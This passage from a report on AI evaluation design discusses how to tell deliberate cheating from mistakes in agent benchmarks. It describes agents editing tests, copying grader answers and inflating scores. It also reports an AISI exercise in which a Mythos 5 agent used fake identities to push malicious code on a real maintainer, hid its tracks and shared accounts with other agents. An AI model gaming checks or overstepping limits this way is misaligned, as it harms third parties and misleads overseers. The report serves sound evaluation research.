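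The agent violated the specification in both the Django run and the counter run, but only the counter run is strong evidence that it did so knowingly. This distinction also limits what *ImpossibleBench* shows about monitors. Monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench problems and 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, but these figures measure how well they recognise a violation, which is easier to label than a motive.

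Even a pass isn't always a violation. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell close to zero, but a few agents still passed. Most of them seemed to have written general solutions that happened to handle the unexpected tests. Because these agents never saw the tests, they can't have tailored their code to them on purpose.

### Where did the exercise end?

An agent in a coding task can read both the instructions and the tests that contradict them, but an agent in a hacking test with internet access may not be able to tell where the exercise stops.

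In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents worked in simulated networks, but AISI also gave them access to the open internet so they could download tools. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

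The figures imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one long series. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how often either model would do this unprompted.

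None of these agents escaped a sandbox. AISI had given them internet access and had not specifically told them to leave real people alone or avoid social engineering. AISI explains that evaluators had not clearly needed such instructions before with models trained to behave well. What the deception shows depends on what the agent believed about the maintainer.

| The agent's belief | What deceiving the maintainer would show |
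|---|---|
| The maintainer was part of the simulation | The agent was playing the attacker, as the exercise required |
| The maintainer was real and a permitted target | The agent deliberately deceived a real person but did not knowingly break a limit |
| The maintainer was real and off limits | The agent knowingly went beyond the exercise |

The false identities and the edited activity are consistent with all three beliefs, because an attacker would hide from its target even in a simulation. They show that the agent meant to deceive the maintainer, but not that it meant to deceive AISI. The messages to other agents are more informative, because an agent that offers to share accounts with others on the same challenge probably understands that the website exists outside its own run. It could still think the website is a simulation that all the agents share.

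A human security tester would normally need permission before deceiving someone outside the client's organisation. Mythos 5's training data probably included this rule, but that doesn't show the model applied it here. AISI describes its evidence about what the agents believed as mixed, and can't yet be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

In some runs, a misconfigured prompt added to the confusion by leading the agent to believe that every solution lay outside the intended scope of the task. An agent might reasonably conclude that the evaluator expected it to go outside that scope. But the prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. A clearer limit might have prevented much of this behavior, as it did in AISI's later simulated tests of Astra.

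AISI groups its incident with others that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. On 30 July 2026, according to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If an agent has reason to think that everything it can reach is simulated, a real company will look like another simulated target. The breach is just as serious for the company, but an auditor would need evidence that the agent had recognised the company as real before concluding that it knowingly went outside the test.

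### Closing the loopholes

An evaluator can avoid many of these disputes by removing the opportunity to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, measured how well this works with 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version of the benchmark, which follows common practice, the agent can find the grading scripts and other useful files, but the designer planted no extra weaknesses.

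In one task, o3 had to find certain record numbers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest search took about eight tool calls. o3 instead found a folder containing the grader's list of the numbers and copied them in two calls. When the designer removed the folder, o3 did the search honestly, so the shortcut had only saved effort.

The hardened version restricts which files agents can open, checks each step of the work, varies intermediate results and protects the scoring system. These changes cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The share of correct solutions went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Exploits had not inflated the earlier figure much, because a separate program that agents couldn't reach recomputed the answers.

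Hardening therefore looks like an easy way to get cleaner scores, but the lower exploit rate doesn't show that the models had become less willing to cheat. The rate fell partly because *Reward Hacking Benchmark* counts opening the grader's folder as an exploit, and hardening removes that folder.

The earlier invented example of 1,000 runs shows the difference. The agent was willing to game the test in 100 of those runs, and there were 80 deliberate edits and 90 mistaken ones. Suppose that a clear ban reduces the deliberate edits to 60 and the mistaken ones to 9.

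| Design of the test | Willing agents | Deliberate edits or attempts | Mistaken edits or attempts | Chance that one was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable file, no clear rule | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Editable file, clear ban | 100 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Locked file, clear ban, attempts logged | 100 | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| Locked file, attempts not logged | 100 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The clear ban cuts the total number of edits by more than half, but each remaining edit is much stronger evidence of the agent's intent. Locking the file protects the score without losing this evidence, as long as the system records the attempts it blocks. Otherwise, an agent that tried to cheat looks the same as one that never considered it.

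The same benchmark also provides direct evidence that a model can be willing to use exploits even if its exploit rate is low. It includes harder versions of its tasks, with more data, misleading extra files and tighter limits, but the same loopholes. Exploit rates rose on these versions for all 13 models. o3's rate went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never used an exploit on the standard tasks, used one in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder tasks. Those two increases are too small to be conclusive individually, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

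*ImpossibleBench* seems to contradict this, because models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. The results probably differ because difficulty affects different things in the two benchmarks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a harder task requires more honest work, while the shortcut stays equally easy. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work never passes, and a complicated project can make cheating harder too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need more time to understand the code before it can find a way around the tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will cheat under pressure should therefore make honest work harder without changing the shortcut.

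### What cheating does to a score

When an evaluator can't close the loopholes in time, it has to decide how to count the runs that used them. This choice heavily affected METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's software tasks take people from a few minutes to more than a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

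| How METR counted a cheating run | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

How a benchmark scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model passes 30% of the tasks, and its time horizon looks shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, it passes 70%, and its horizon looks longer. If the cheating runs are excluded, it passes three of six, which puts its horizon at exactly 20 hours.

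The effect is especially strong for long tasks because there are few of them. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that excluding the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World.

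Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task but took the shortcut instead, as o3 did with the log. Counting it as success treats the shortcut as equivalent to the skill being tested. Leaving the runs out is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved, but a model may well cheat most when it is stuck. Rerunning the disputed tasks with the loophole closed would provide evidence of what the model can do honestly.

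### Designing a test that can support a verdict

An auditor first needs a stated rule about which methods agents may use and where they may use them. For a hacking test with internet access, the rule should list the systems that agents may attack and state whether they may contact people. The evaluator shouldn't rely on the rule alone for safety. AISI now plans finer controls on what its agents can reach in simulated networks, along with monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

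The evaluator should also know whether each task is solvable. For ordinary tasks, this means having at least one working solution and checking that the scorer accepts it. Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come from a collection of published attacks, so they are known to be solvable, but many of its other tasks have not been shown to be. AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. Impossible tasks are still useful if the evaluator includes them knowingly and keeps a list, because the evaluator then knows to investigate any pass on them.

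Agents need a way to report that a task is impossible and stop, and using it correctly should score better than failing. Otherwise the benchmark gives them a reason to keep trying after they have found that a task is impossible. The option can make agents give up on tasks they could have solved, but Zhong and colleagues found that this loss was fairly small. Offering it also makes cheating stronger evidence of intent, because the agent worked around the test when it could clearly have reported the problem.

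The logs must be out of the agent's reach and include blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Before the test begins, evaluators should plan to keep the model, the environment and the original budgets available for reruns. METR didn't have the main model from the Hugging Face attack, so it couldn't check whether an honest exit would have stopped the attack. A benchmark can build in some of these comparisons by preparing each task in matched versions, such as solvable and impossible, or with and without an explicit ban.

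Planted loopholes make many of these conditions easier to meet, because the evaluator knows where each one is and can detect its use automatically. But some are conspicuous, such as a test file that demands two different answers to the same question or an answer key in an unlocked folder. A model may recognise them as a test, and the recorded rate of exploitation would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real work.

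Loopholes that arise naturally, like those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, are less likely to look staged than planted ones. But the evaluator has to find them first, may miss some, and often can't say whether the agent had been told not to use them. Using both kinds can help show whether a model is spotting the planted ones. If it exploits natural loopholes but leaves alone planted ones that are just as easy to exploit and just as clearly forbidden, it may have recognised the planted ones as a test.
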